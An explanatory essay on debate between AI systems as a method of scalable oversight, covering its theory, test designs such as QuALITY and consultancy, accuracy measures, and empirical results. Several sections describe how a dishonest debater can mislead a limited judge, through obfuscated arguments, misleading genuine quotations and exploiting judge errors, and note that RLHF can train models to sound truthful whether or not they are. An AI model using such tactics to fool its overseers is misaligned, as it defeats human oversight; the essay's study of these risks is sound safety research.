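# Which Kinds of Questions to Test AI Debate On

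## How does debate between AI systems work as oversight, and how is it tested?

Debate is a way of supervising AI systems in which two of them argue over an answer and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which side is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a judge who could not find the answer alone could still pick the winner of an argument about it, and that AI systems trained to win such arguments would therefore learn to tell the truth. Researchers have since tested debate mostly on short questions with known answers, but it is intended for work that judges cannot easily check. How well the results carry over to that work depends a good deal on the kind of question.

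### Judging what one cannot check

Developers train today's assistants largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the well-rated kind more frequent. The method needs raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard that is. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Other tasks are beyond the person's own skill but have results that are easy to recognise, such as a robot's backflip. In a third group, an answer can have a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, and so might a criticism of that criticism. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches a point that the judge can settle.

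The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* includes the example of an AI system that writes a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation, which is then rated by someone who does not understand the science. Those ratings still shape the model's behavior. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Scalable oversight is the search for feedback methods that stay accurate as models become more capable than their supervisors, and debate is one of several candidates.

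### The game proposed in 2018

In the original game, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a judge reads everything and names a winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

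The judge never hears a full comparison of Alaska and Bali. That would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single branch of it, which is why it can be short. It is also why Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through. When two strong opponents each choose their best move, the branch they end up on is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two Go professionals tells an amateur which of them is probably better. (On paper, perfect play takes a limited judge remarkably far, for reasons that come from complexity theory.)

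Debate depends on what the proposal calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors did not claim to have proved this for people arguing in ordinary language. They called it an empirical question for each setting, so researchers test it with experiments.

### One debate on a reading question

The most common test uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. A question might ask, for example, why a starship captain hid a message from her crew. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with language models in every role and also with human judges.

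1. The experimenters keep two answer options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and assign one to each debater. Say that the captain wanted to prevent a panic, or that somebody had bribed her.
2. Both debaters read the story, typically about 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The judge sees only the question and the two options.
3. In the first round each debater writes up to 150 words without seeing the other's argument. Debaters can quote the story, and a program checks each quotation and marks those that match the text.
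4. Two more rounds follow, in which each debater can attack what the other wrote earlier. One side quotes a line in which a stranger offers the captain money. The other quotes the next line, in which she throws him out.
5. The judge reads the transcript, at most 900 words in all, and picks an answer. The experimenters compare the verdict with the answer key, the record of correct answers.

Michael and colleagues ran a looser version with people as debaters and judges. The judge could question both sides, stated after each round how probable each answer seemed, and decided when to stop. Each extra round carried a small point penalty for the judge, because with unlimited rounds the debaters could eventually quote the entire story.

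In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. In both studies, the experimenters instead make one debater defend a false answer, so that exactly one side is right and the verdict is easy to score. Irving and colleagues did the same in a small experiment of their own. They reasoned that if an honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system that learned to play well would become honest. That argument requires the honest player to beat every possible liar, but an experiment tests only the liars its debaters are able to play.

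"Debate" also has a second meaning in AI research. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues introduced multiagent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) class this as a way to improve a model's own mathematics and factual accuracy, and mention a later finding that it did no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses. The method has no weaker judge, and no copy is assigned to defend the wrong answer, so its results are weak evidence about how well debate works as oversight.

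### What each comparison isolates

A judge's accuracy after a debate, say 76%, doesn't by itself show how much the judge learned from the debate, if anything. Experimenters therefore run the same questions under other conditions for comparison.

The obvious baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers without help from a stronger model. Comparing debate with this baseline shows whether that help improved the judge's answers. On a reading question the baseline is easy to beat, because a judge who hasn't seen the story can do little but guess, and almost any procedure that gives the judge pieces of the story will beat guessing. When the judge and debaters see the same material, the baseline is much harder to beat, and debate may well fail to do so.

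In consultancy, the stronger model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may ask it questions. The experimenters assign the answer so that it is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues gave the consultant 300 words per argument and each debater 150, so that the judge read the same amount in both settings. The comparison therefore measures the effect of having an opponent whose job is to object. Michael and colleagues, who introduced it, meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which an expert deliberately misleads a rater who has no other source of information.

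In open consultancy, the consultant chooses the answer itself. This is closer to how people use AI systems, but high accuracy may reflect only that the consultant was honest and competent on the questions asked. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary procedure called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses freely and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, chose the correct answer over 90% of the time. Such a judge would therefore also score over 90%, without providing any oversight. The informative cases are those where the consultant chose wrongly, because they show whether the judge noticed.

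Ordinary consultancy, by contrast, is too easy for debate to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, following a caution from Kenton and colleagues, observe that a win for debate over consultancy amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That result is useful but unsurprising, so a claim that debate works as oversight also needs a comparison with direct answering.

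### Sandwiching

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, which makes it hard to test, because experimenters need to check the answers to score the judge. The usual solution is sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Samuel Bowman and colleagues put into practice in 2022. It uses a model that is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts use the model and some oversight procedure to try to reach the answers the experts would give. If they succeed, this suggests that experts using the same procedure with a stronger model might get reliable answers to questions they couldn't answer alone.

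That last step is an extrapolation, and no sandwiching experiment can test it directly. Most debate studies also simplify the sandwiching setup. Kenton and colleagues describe their version as using an answer key in place of the experts and a weaker language model in place of the non-experts, which makes it practical to run thousands of experiments. Michael and colleagues instead had skilled human debaters play the part of future AI systems.

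### What a test question has to supply

Not every question with a known answer makes a useful test. Four properties matter, and few kinds of question have them all.

Testing debate requires questions with a trustworthy answer key, which even carefully written reading questions don't fully provide. When Michael and colleagues had debaters rate the official answers after each debate, the debaters marked 10% of the questions as completely arguable and another 3% as having the wrong official answer. Such questions limit the score that even a perfect judge could reach. They also change the judge's task, because judges in that study knew they were guessing which option the question's author had marked as correct, and this is not the same as finding the truth when the question is badly written.

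Test questions need a real gap between the debaters and the judge, because debate adds nothing if the judge could have done as well alone. The gap can also close during the debate. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) gave this as a reason to look beyond QuALITY, where the judge in a long enough debate can read the quoted story and ignore the debaters.

Each question needs a wrong answer that somebody can argue well, because rejecting an absurd option doesn't show that a judge can resist a clever lie. QuALITY includes ratings of which wrong option is the most tempting. Mathematics problems come with no wrong options, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had a model invent them. This easily goes wrong, so they told the model to prefer conceptual mistakes over arithmetic slips, discard impossible results such as a negative height, and remove differences of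 style that might give the false solution away.

**The judge should not already know the answer.** Questions about fiction work well for this. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of their debates with a probability between 45% and 55% for each option. This is harder to ensure with language models, because the QuALITY stories used in these debates are in the public domain and may have been in a model's training data. Khan and colleagues checked for this by having the judge models answer with no story and no debate. The models scored 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

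The first and last of these are hard to satisfy together, because someone must know the answer with confidence while the judge does not. The experimenter therefore has to either hide information from the judge or choose a judge who knows less about the subject.

### Information gaps and capability gaps

Debaters have an information gap over the judge when they can see material that the judge cannot, and a capability gap when they see the same material but reason better or know more about the subject. Debate as oversight is mainly about capability gaps, but experimenters have mainly studied information gaps. This substitution began with Irving and colleagues, who could not find systems more capable than people at the tasks they cared about and so decided to use debaters with more information instead of better reasoning.

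"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate with an image classifier in place of a human judge. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the classifier, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the two programs chose the six pixels, even though the program arguing for a wrong digit could use whichever of the nine worked best.

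But the dishonest debater could not fake a pixel, and Khan and colleagues say that their results likewise hold only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not detect it. With a capability gap, there is often no such evidence to check claims against. A judge who cannot follow a proof can already see every line of it, so quoting it again does not help. The judge must follow the reasoning or take somebody's word for it. However, the judge also has the whole problem to work with and may form a sound opinion unaided, which makes direct answering a stronger alternative to debate. Good results across an information gap are therefore weak evidence about a capability gap. Kenton and colleagues built their study around this distinction, with some tasks in which the judge cannot see an article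 and others in which nothing is hidden.

### Measures

Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the answer key. It counts hesitant and certain verdicts equally, which is a drawback if the aim is a judge that abstains when unsure. Bowman wanted such a judge and accepted that many debates might end undecided, as long as the confident verdicts were right. Some studies therefore also record the judge's probabilities.

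The gain over direct answering is judge accuracy under debate minus judge accuracy alone. In the main language-model experiment of Khan and colleagues the judge scored 48% alone and 75.6% after a debate, a gain of 27.6 percentage points. To say whether this is much, one needs to know how much there was to gain. A judge model that read the full story scored 92.5%. Gap recovered puts the three numbers together:

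gap recovered = (accuracy with debate − weak baseline) ÷ (upper reference − weak baseline)

Debate recovered (75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48), or about 62%, of the gap between the judge-alone score and the upper reference score. Consultancy, which scored 54%, recovered about 13%. If the upper reference were a perfect score, the same debates would have recovered only 53%. The fraction also becomes erratic when the two reference scores are close together. If a judge alone scores 80% and the upper reference is 84%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the debate score changes the fraction by 25 percentage points.

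All of these measure how well the judge did. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that oversight should instead be evaluated by how strongly the procedure rewards an AI system for telling the truth. Their agent score difference compares two runs of the same question. In one, the system argues for the true answer, and the judge then gives that answer a probability p(true). In the other, the system argues for the false answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability p(false).

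agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, since they come from separate conversations. OpenTrust now correctly scores zero, because the judge believes everything and both probabilities are 1. In a debate between identical debaters who write simultaneously, the two runs produce the same transcript, so the measure carries the same information as the judge's score. In consultancy, the measure and the judge's score carry different information, which is the paper's main criticism of earlier comparisons.

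They tested the measure on 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as judge and stronger models as debaters. Some debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked. Scores used squared errors instead of logarithms, with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, direct answering 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. Consultancy therefore rewarded honesty far less than direct answering did, and debate rewarded it only slightly more. With one judge model and 100 easy problems, debate's slight advantage could easily fail to replicate. Consultancy's shortfall is too large to dismiss for the same reason, and it suggests that beating consultancy is a poor measure of success.

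### Prompted debate and debate training

Nearly everything described so far is prompted debate, in which experimenters instruct an already trained model to argue for an answer. The 2018 proposal is about debate training, in which the judge's verdicts determine the debaters' rewards. In Bowman's simple example, if the judge is 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A receives a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one. Over many debates, both learn what wins. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory predicts accurate supervision only once this learning is complete.

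Tests with prompted debaters can underestimate or overestimate how well debate works. These debaters have not practiced refuting lies, so trained debaters might serve the judge better. But they have also not practiced judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, and a model trained to be honest and helpful may be bad at lying. Michael and colleagues saw signs of this weakness when their judges faced a single dishonest consultant. The judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when the consultant was GPT-4, but only 60% of the time when it was a skilled human. A procedure that looks safe in tests with a weak liar may therefore be unsafe with a more skilled one.

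Researchers can imitate some of the pressure to win without further training. Khan and colleagues had each debater draft up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. This method can only select among arguments the model was already likely to write, whereas reinforcement learning can find strategies that nobody has seen.

Prompted tests cannot settle the matter for another reason. Irving and colleagues expected that, after training, the system could state its answer without a debate. Success therefore depends on whether that answer is true, and judge accuracy measures only the quality of the training signal meant to make it true.

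## Which questions should debate be able to settle in theory?

In theory, whether debate can settle a question depends mostly on how the question breaks into smaller ones, assuming both debaters play as well as possible. In theorists' versions of debate, one debater, Alice, proposes an answer and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob's objections narrow the dispute to a single small claim, and whoever is right about that claim wins.

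### From a large claim to a small one

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would go for a large change to a computer program. Alice wrote the change and says it works. Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to show the value is right. Bob disputes one step, a call to a library of existing code, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the live system runs a different version from the documented one. The judge can now check which version is installed without having read the program.

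In general, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Alice states an answer and splits it into sub-claims that, if all true, would make the answer true.
2. Bob picks a sub-claim that he thinks is false.
3. Alice splits that sub-claim in the same way, and Bob picks again.
4. Once the disputed claim is small enough, the judge checks it. Alice wins if it is true and Bob wins if it is false.

Suppose each claim splits into four sub-claims, and this continues for ten levels. The full argument then has 4^10 = 1,048,576 end points. The debate follows only one path through it, so Alice states 40 sub-claims and the judge checks one end point.

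One is enough if Bob plays well. When Alice's answer is false, at least one of her four sub-claims must be false, because four true ones would have made the answer true. Bob picks a false one, the same reasoning applies to it, and after ten picks the judge is looking at a false end point. When the answer is true and Alice splits it honestly, every end point is true and Bob loses wherever he goes. (Alice could also offer four true sub-claims that don't add up to her answer, so the judge has to be able to recognise a bad split.)

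But Bob has to know which sub-claim is false. If only one end point is false and he picks at random, his chance of reaching it is less than one in a million.

### The 2018 result

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to find out how far this narrowing could go. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, this judge can settle only questions it can solve itself. If a debater can give it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. Adding a second debater who can object to the solution extends the range of questions the judge can settle, and more turns extend it further. If the number of turns can grow polynomially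 with the length of the question, optimal debate lets the judge decide any problem in PSPACE.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. One example is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go. Trying every line of play would take extremely long, but the computer only has to remember the current line and can reuse the same memory for the next one.

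Irving and colleagues also give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576, which is one too many, and that 43,390 of them are in the lower half. This leaves 38,636 for the upper half, which actually contains 38,635. Bob disputes the count for the upper half, Alice splits that half and gives a count for each part, and they continue this way. After twenty halvings in all, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's sums and test whether that number is prime.

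The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- Both debaters play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power.
- The judge makes no mistakes about the final claim.
- The debaters cannot forge what the judge looks at.
- The question has a definite answer. The method for simulating a long process, for example, works only if the process involves no chance.

Applying the theorem to a trained system also requires assuming that training finds the optimal strategies. Irving and colleagues described their results as "analogies only" and did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They hoped that the judge's ability need not limit a system trained by debate.

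### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, so Bob may not be able to tell which sub-claim is false. Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran into this problem in *Debate update* when they tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics and other questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated argument problem.

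The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have found these primes. Alice falsely claims that the number is prime, then splits her claim into two sub-claims, that it has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none above X. Bob can quickly test whether the number is prime, so he knows that one of the two sub-claims is false. But if he could reliably say which one, he could find the factors. Alice keeps splitting her claims, and almost every claim the judge might check is true.

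Bob can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long and correct argument. The judge hears much the same exchange in both cases, and any single step the judge checks will almost always be right.

Barnes and Christiano worried more about the physics arguments than about the RSA example, which they did not expect to cause trouble because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. A dishonest debater builds a physics argument by picking a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, arguing for it, and repeating. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost any conclusion. Honest arguments could look just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two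 honest arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. The judge would often have needed at least 99% confidence in an end point to side with the honest debater.

These observations come from human debates, so they don't show how often a trained model would find such arguments. The difficulty isn't limited to humans, though, because it is possible to know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Later work has developed both options.

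### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Because she does this, she can't hide a flaw inside a sub-claim she never spells out. Bob goes through all the steps and points to one, and the judge checks only that one. The protocol is doubly efficient because the judge needs a fixed number of human judgments however long the argument is, and honest debating takes only polynomial effort, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

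A second version allows for disagreement between people. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and asks Alice to review the published studies, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one study and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the experimenters ask actual raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three-quarters. To keep the number of human judgments low, small errors in such estimates must not have a large effect on the overall answer. If a small change in each judgment's probability can change the probability of the final answer by K times as much, the number of human judgments needed grows with K².

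The drawback is the length of the argument. In the example with ten levels, Alice would have to write out more than a million end points. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an AI system's own reasoning may be quite short while the version a person could check is too long to produce. Splitting the argument recursively and exploring only part of it would avoid this length but bring back the obfuscation problem.

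The judge, at least, need not read much of a long transcript. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that the judge must look up, in the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly. Take a computation made of s logic gates, each of which turns two input bits into one output bit. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one that he says is wrong, which takes log₂ s bits, and the judge then looks up that gate's output and its two inputs:

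debate query complexity ≤ log₂ s + 3

For a million gates, this comes to about 23 bits. The paper also proves that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for everything in PSPACE. It gives a figure of around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, but that is close to the minimum for any question that depends on all its bits. If the computation needed a trillion gates, the formula would give about 43 bits.

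Even 43 bits would be very little. However, the PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address the problem of obfuscated arguments. Bits are also a poor measure of human attention. To decide whether one step of a legal argument holds, a judge must read it and understand its terms, and may need some of the context.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, takes the other option and changes Bob's job. He now estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The next round is about that sub-claim. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more when the error is larger. In the last round, human judgment replaces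 Bob's estimates as the standard.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false sub-claim among four, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each a 25% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by 25 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about 6 points, so she gains very little by obfuscating.

An honest Alice now has a new problem, because Bob can attack a correct argument by casting slight doubt on many of its parts. The protocol therefore requires her argument to be stable. If each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then

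probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

where a small ρ means a stable argument. The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when in fact two-thirds do. To overturn the majority, one-sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Picking that quarter at random gives each favourable study a probability of 1/4 of being wrong, and the conclusion is then certainly wrong, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion instead needs 99 steps that must all be true, one error ruins it. Picking the bad step at random gives each step a probability of only 1/99 of being wrong, so ρ = 99.

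If Alice can't find a stable argument, she loses even when she is right, so the protocol rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones. Alice must also know the answers to her own sub-claims, and she can't use many at once, because the bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims per level. That factor is 4,096 for four sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error. Three researchers found it and repaired it by changing the definition of stability, and they later joined as co-authors.

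*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of questions with a simpler rule. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes, she loses at once. Otherwise, he draws one sub-claim at random for the next round, with more weight on those that matter more. Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she claimed must then fail to support her, so a random draw has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of them. If she claims 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob objects that her conclusion is too sensitive.

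Over d levels, one run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the debaters have to repeat the debate roughly ρ^d times, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the question. If ρ = 4 and each claim splits into 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, ρ^d is only 64, while the whole argument has 970,299 end points. But when a conclusion requires every sub-claim to be true, ρ equals the number of sub-claims, and debate saves nothing over checking every end point. The earlier example of four sub-claims on ten levels is such an argument, and a Bob who cannot tell which part is false would need about a million runs.

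This guarantee is stronger than the 2025 one, which holds only on average over many questions and requires Bob to adapt his strategy to Alice's. Here, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on a given argument if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can query but not look inside. All the earlier theory treats human judgment this way, so a substantially better protocol would need a new assumption about how people judge.

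Robust arguments may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives procedures that use a single AI system, including one for computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong. Debate's guarantees depend on at least one side playing honestly and well, but *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) stresses that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted.

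### Can debaters learn to play this well?

Showing that an honest debater has a winning strategy does not show that training will find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that learning should be central to the theory of debate. They doubt that future AI systems will surpass people mainly by solving the hardest computational problems, because probably no physical computer can efficiently solve the worst cases of those problems. When a system seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, it has more likely learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature. That advantage comes from experience, and the debaters may have no short argument that conveys it to a judge.

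Lechner and colleagues model debaters who face a series of questions without knowing the rule by which the judge decides, and who learn only the verdict after each debate. They construct cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn to answer correctly, although cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. They also find that in some cases the best learner makes d mistakes in total with a perfect judge, but every learner makes on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge errs k times. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answer to each question and k of those answers are wrong, its error rate eventually falls to about the rate of wrong answers. With debate, the error rate may stay several times higher than the rate of wrong verdicts.

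Both results concern specially constructed cases, so they don't show that typical training would fail. I would still take the second result seriously, because the protocols above mostly treat human judgments as correct by definition. The second result also doesn't depend on judge hacking, since the debaters need not be looking for the judge's mistakes.

### What a subject area needs

A subject suits debate if its claims break into parts that a judge can follow. Many expert beliefs don't break down this way. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justifiably 90% confident of far more conclusions than they could defend to a layperson step by step, because much of their confidence comes from experience. Questions within one subject can also differ in how well they break down. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company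 records to determine which laws the company has violated. A few documents might be enough to establish one violation, but the claim that there were none depends on every page, since any of them could contain evidence of one.

The judge also has to check the end points reliably. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who reviews a single model's claim through a series of small checks. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, a true claim survives 20 checks about 82% of the time and 100 checks about 37% of the time. These errors don't accumulate in a debate that ends in one check, but they do in the repeated debates of Li and colleagues.

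An honest debater must be able to find the flaw in a false argument, or at least have a fair chance of hitting it by random sampling. Subjects differ most on this requirement. A mathematical proof usually depends on every step, so random sampling tests it poorly, but if one debater can write the proof out in full, the other can search it line by line. A review of drug trials may be too large to write out and still be easy to test by sampling, as long as a clear majority of the trials agree. A long plan is hard to check by either method if every step must go right and nobody can write it out completely.

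These guarantees apply to optimal play or fully trained debaters, so they are not refuted when a debate between models that were only prompted fails to help the judge. A more direct test would train debaters on two sets of questions that differ only in stability, such as claims that two-thirds of studies support and claims on which studies split 50 to 49.

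## What do short reading questions with a hidden text show?

When only the debaters can read the story, debate usually makes judges more accurate than they are alone or with a single consultant. Most of the gain seems to come from the quotations the judge sees. Refutation, which the 2018 proposal depends on, has made little measurable difference. These experiments are therefore better evidence that debate can pass on information than that it can expose bad reasoning.

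### Why QuALITY became the usual test

QuALITY, which Richard Yuanzhe Pang et al. released in 2021, consists mostly of questions about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The question writers read the whole story first and tried to make the wrong options tempting. Other readers then answered the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the text. For their debates, Michael et al. and Khan et al. chose questions that every untimed reader answered correctly and most timed readers got wrong, so the questions have clear answers that are hard to guess.

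Experimenters can create an information gap just by withholding the story from the judge. The judge doesn't have to be less capable than the debaters, so Khan and colleagues could use GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model they had, in both roles. Long stories also help a dishonest debater, because they usually contain a few lines that seem to support the wrong option. On general-knowledge and mathematics questions, models that had to defend a false answer often conceded or pointed out their own errors.

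A quotation counts as verified if a program finds the same words in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

The program can't tell whether a quotation supports the claim. In one transcript from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the debaters argue about why a family is travelling together. One defends the wrong answer, that they hope to make money, by quoting the grandfather's remark that he made a hundred million dollars and his relatives are waiting to inherit it. The quotation is genuine, but it is about a fortune he already has, so it doesn't show that the family is travelling to make money.

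### Early debates that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let judges see the story, but only for 90 seconds. Writers who had read the whole story wrote one short argument for each answer, with up to three quotations. The 194 judges, recruited online, worked under three conditions: with the story alone, with the story and the quotations, and with the story, the quotations and the arguments. They were most accurate with the story and the quotations, and adding the arguments didn't help.

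One possible reason was that neither argument addressed the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore had writers counter each argument and find quotations to support the counter-argument. They also selected the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. The judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time when they saw all the quotations but no arguments, and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference is not significant.

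The judges could also abstain. When the scoring rewarded caution more strongly, they answered wrongly 13.7% of the time without arguments and 13.3% with them, so the arguments did not noticeably reduce cautious judges' errors either.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues gave the judge no direct access to the story. Each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn. The 19 participants included 12 students from New York University's debate team. Khan and colleagues then used GPT-4-Turbo as the debater, with each argument chosen from 16 drafts, and used both people and models as judges. The table gives the judge accuracy in each setting.

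| Study | Debaters | Judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | not run | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | not run | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The ten-point advantage with human debaters is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was also imperfect, because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. Khan and colleagues found an advantage of the same size with different debaters and judges, which makes the result much more credible.

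GPT-4 showed no such advantage in the earlier study, probably because it debated badly. It gave the judge about a third as much new quoted text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of the text it quoted had already been quoted. Its weakness as a liar also raised the consultancy score.

Judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right, but judges who were nearly certain were still overconfident in one study. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. But in the human debates of Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. An overseer who acts only on near-certain verdicts would still make more mistakes than the judges' stated confidence implies.

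### Making the debaters more persuasive

If debate is to be used to supervise stronger systems, the judge's accuracy should not fall as the debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues tested this with 20 debaters, which they built from four models by varying how many drafts each argument came from and whether another model criticised it first. They rated the debaters in a tournament, then had each one debate a copy of itself. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate.

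The consultancy trend partly reflects a gullible judge. Julian Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues also report that the debate trend is unclear among the strongest debaters, which are at GPT-4's level.

None of these debaters had been trained to debate. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic reported on single-round QuALITY debates using a version of Claude 2 trained with reinforcement learning to win them. The training did not significantly increase judge accuracy.

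Arnesen and colleagues did find an increase, using Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first trained it to imitate transcripts of earlier debates and then had it debate itself:

1. At each of its turns, the model writes two versions of its speech, and the debate continues separately from each.
2. The judge reads every finished debate and says how confident it is in each answer.
3. A speech's score is the judge's average confidence in the speaker's answer, taken over the debates that continue from that speech.
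4. Training makes the higher-scoring version more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely.

This procedure includes no information about which answer is correct. The researchers trained the judge, a GPT-4-Turbo model, on human verdicts because the ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the one that had only learned to imitate. Training consultants the same way brought no such gain.

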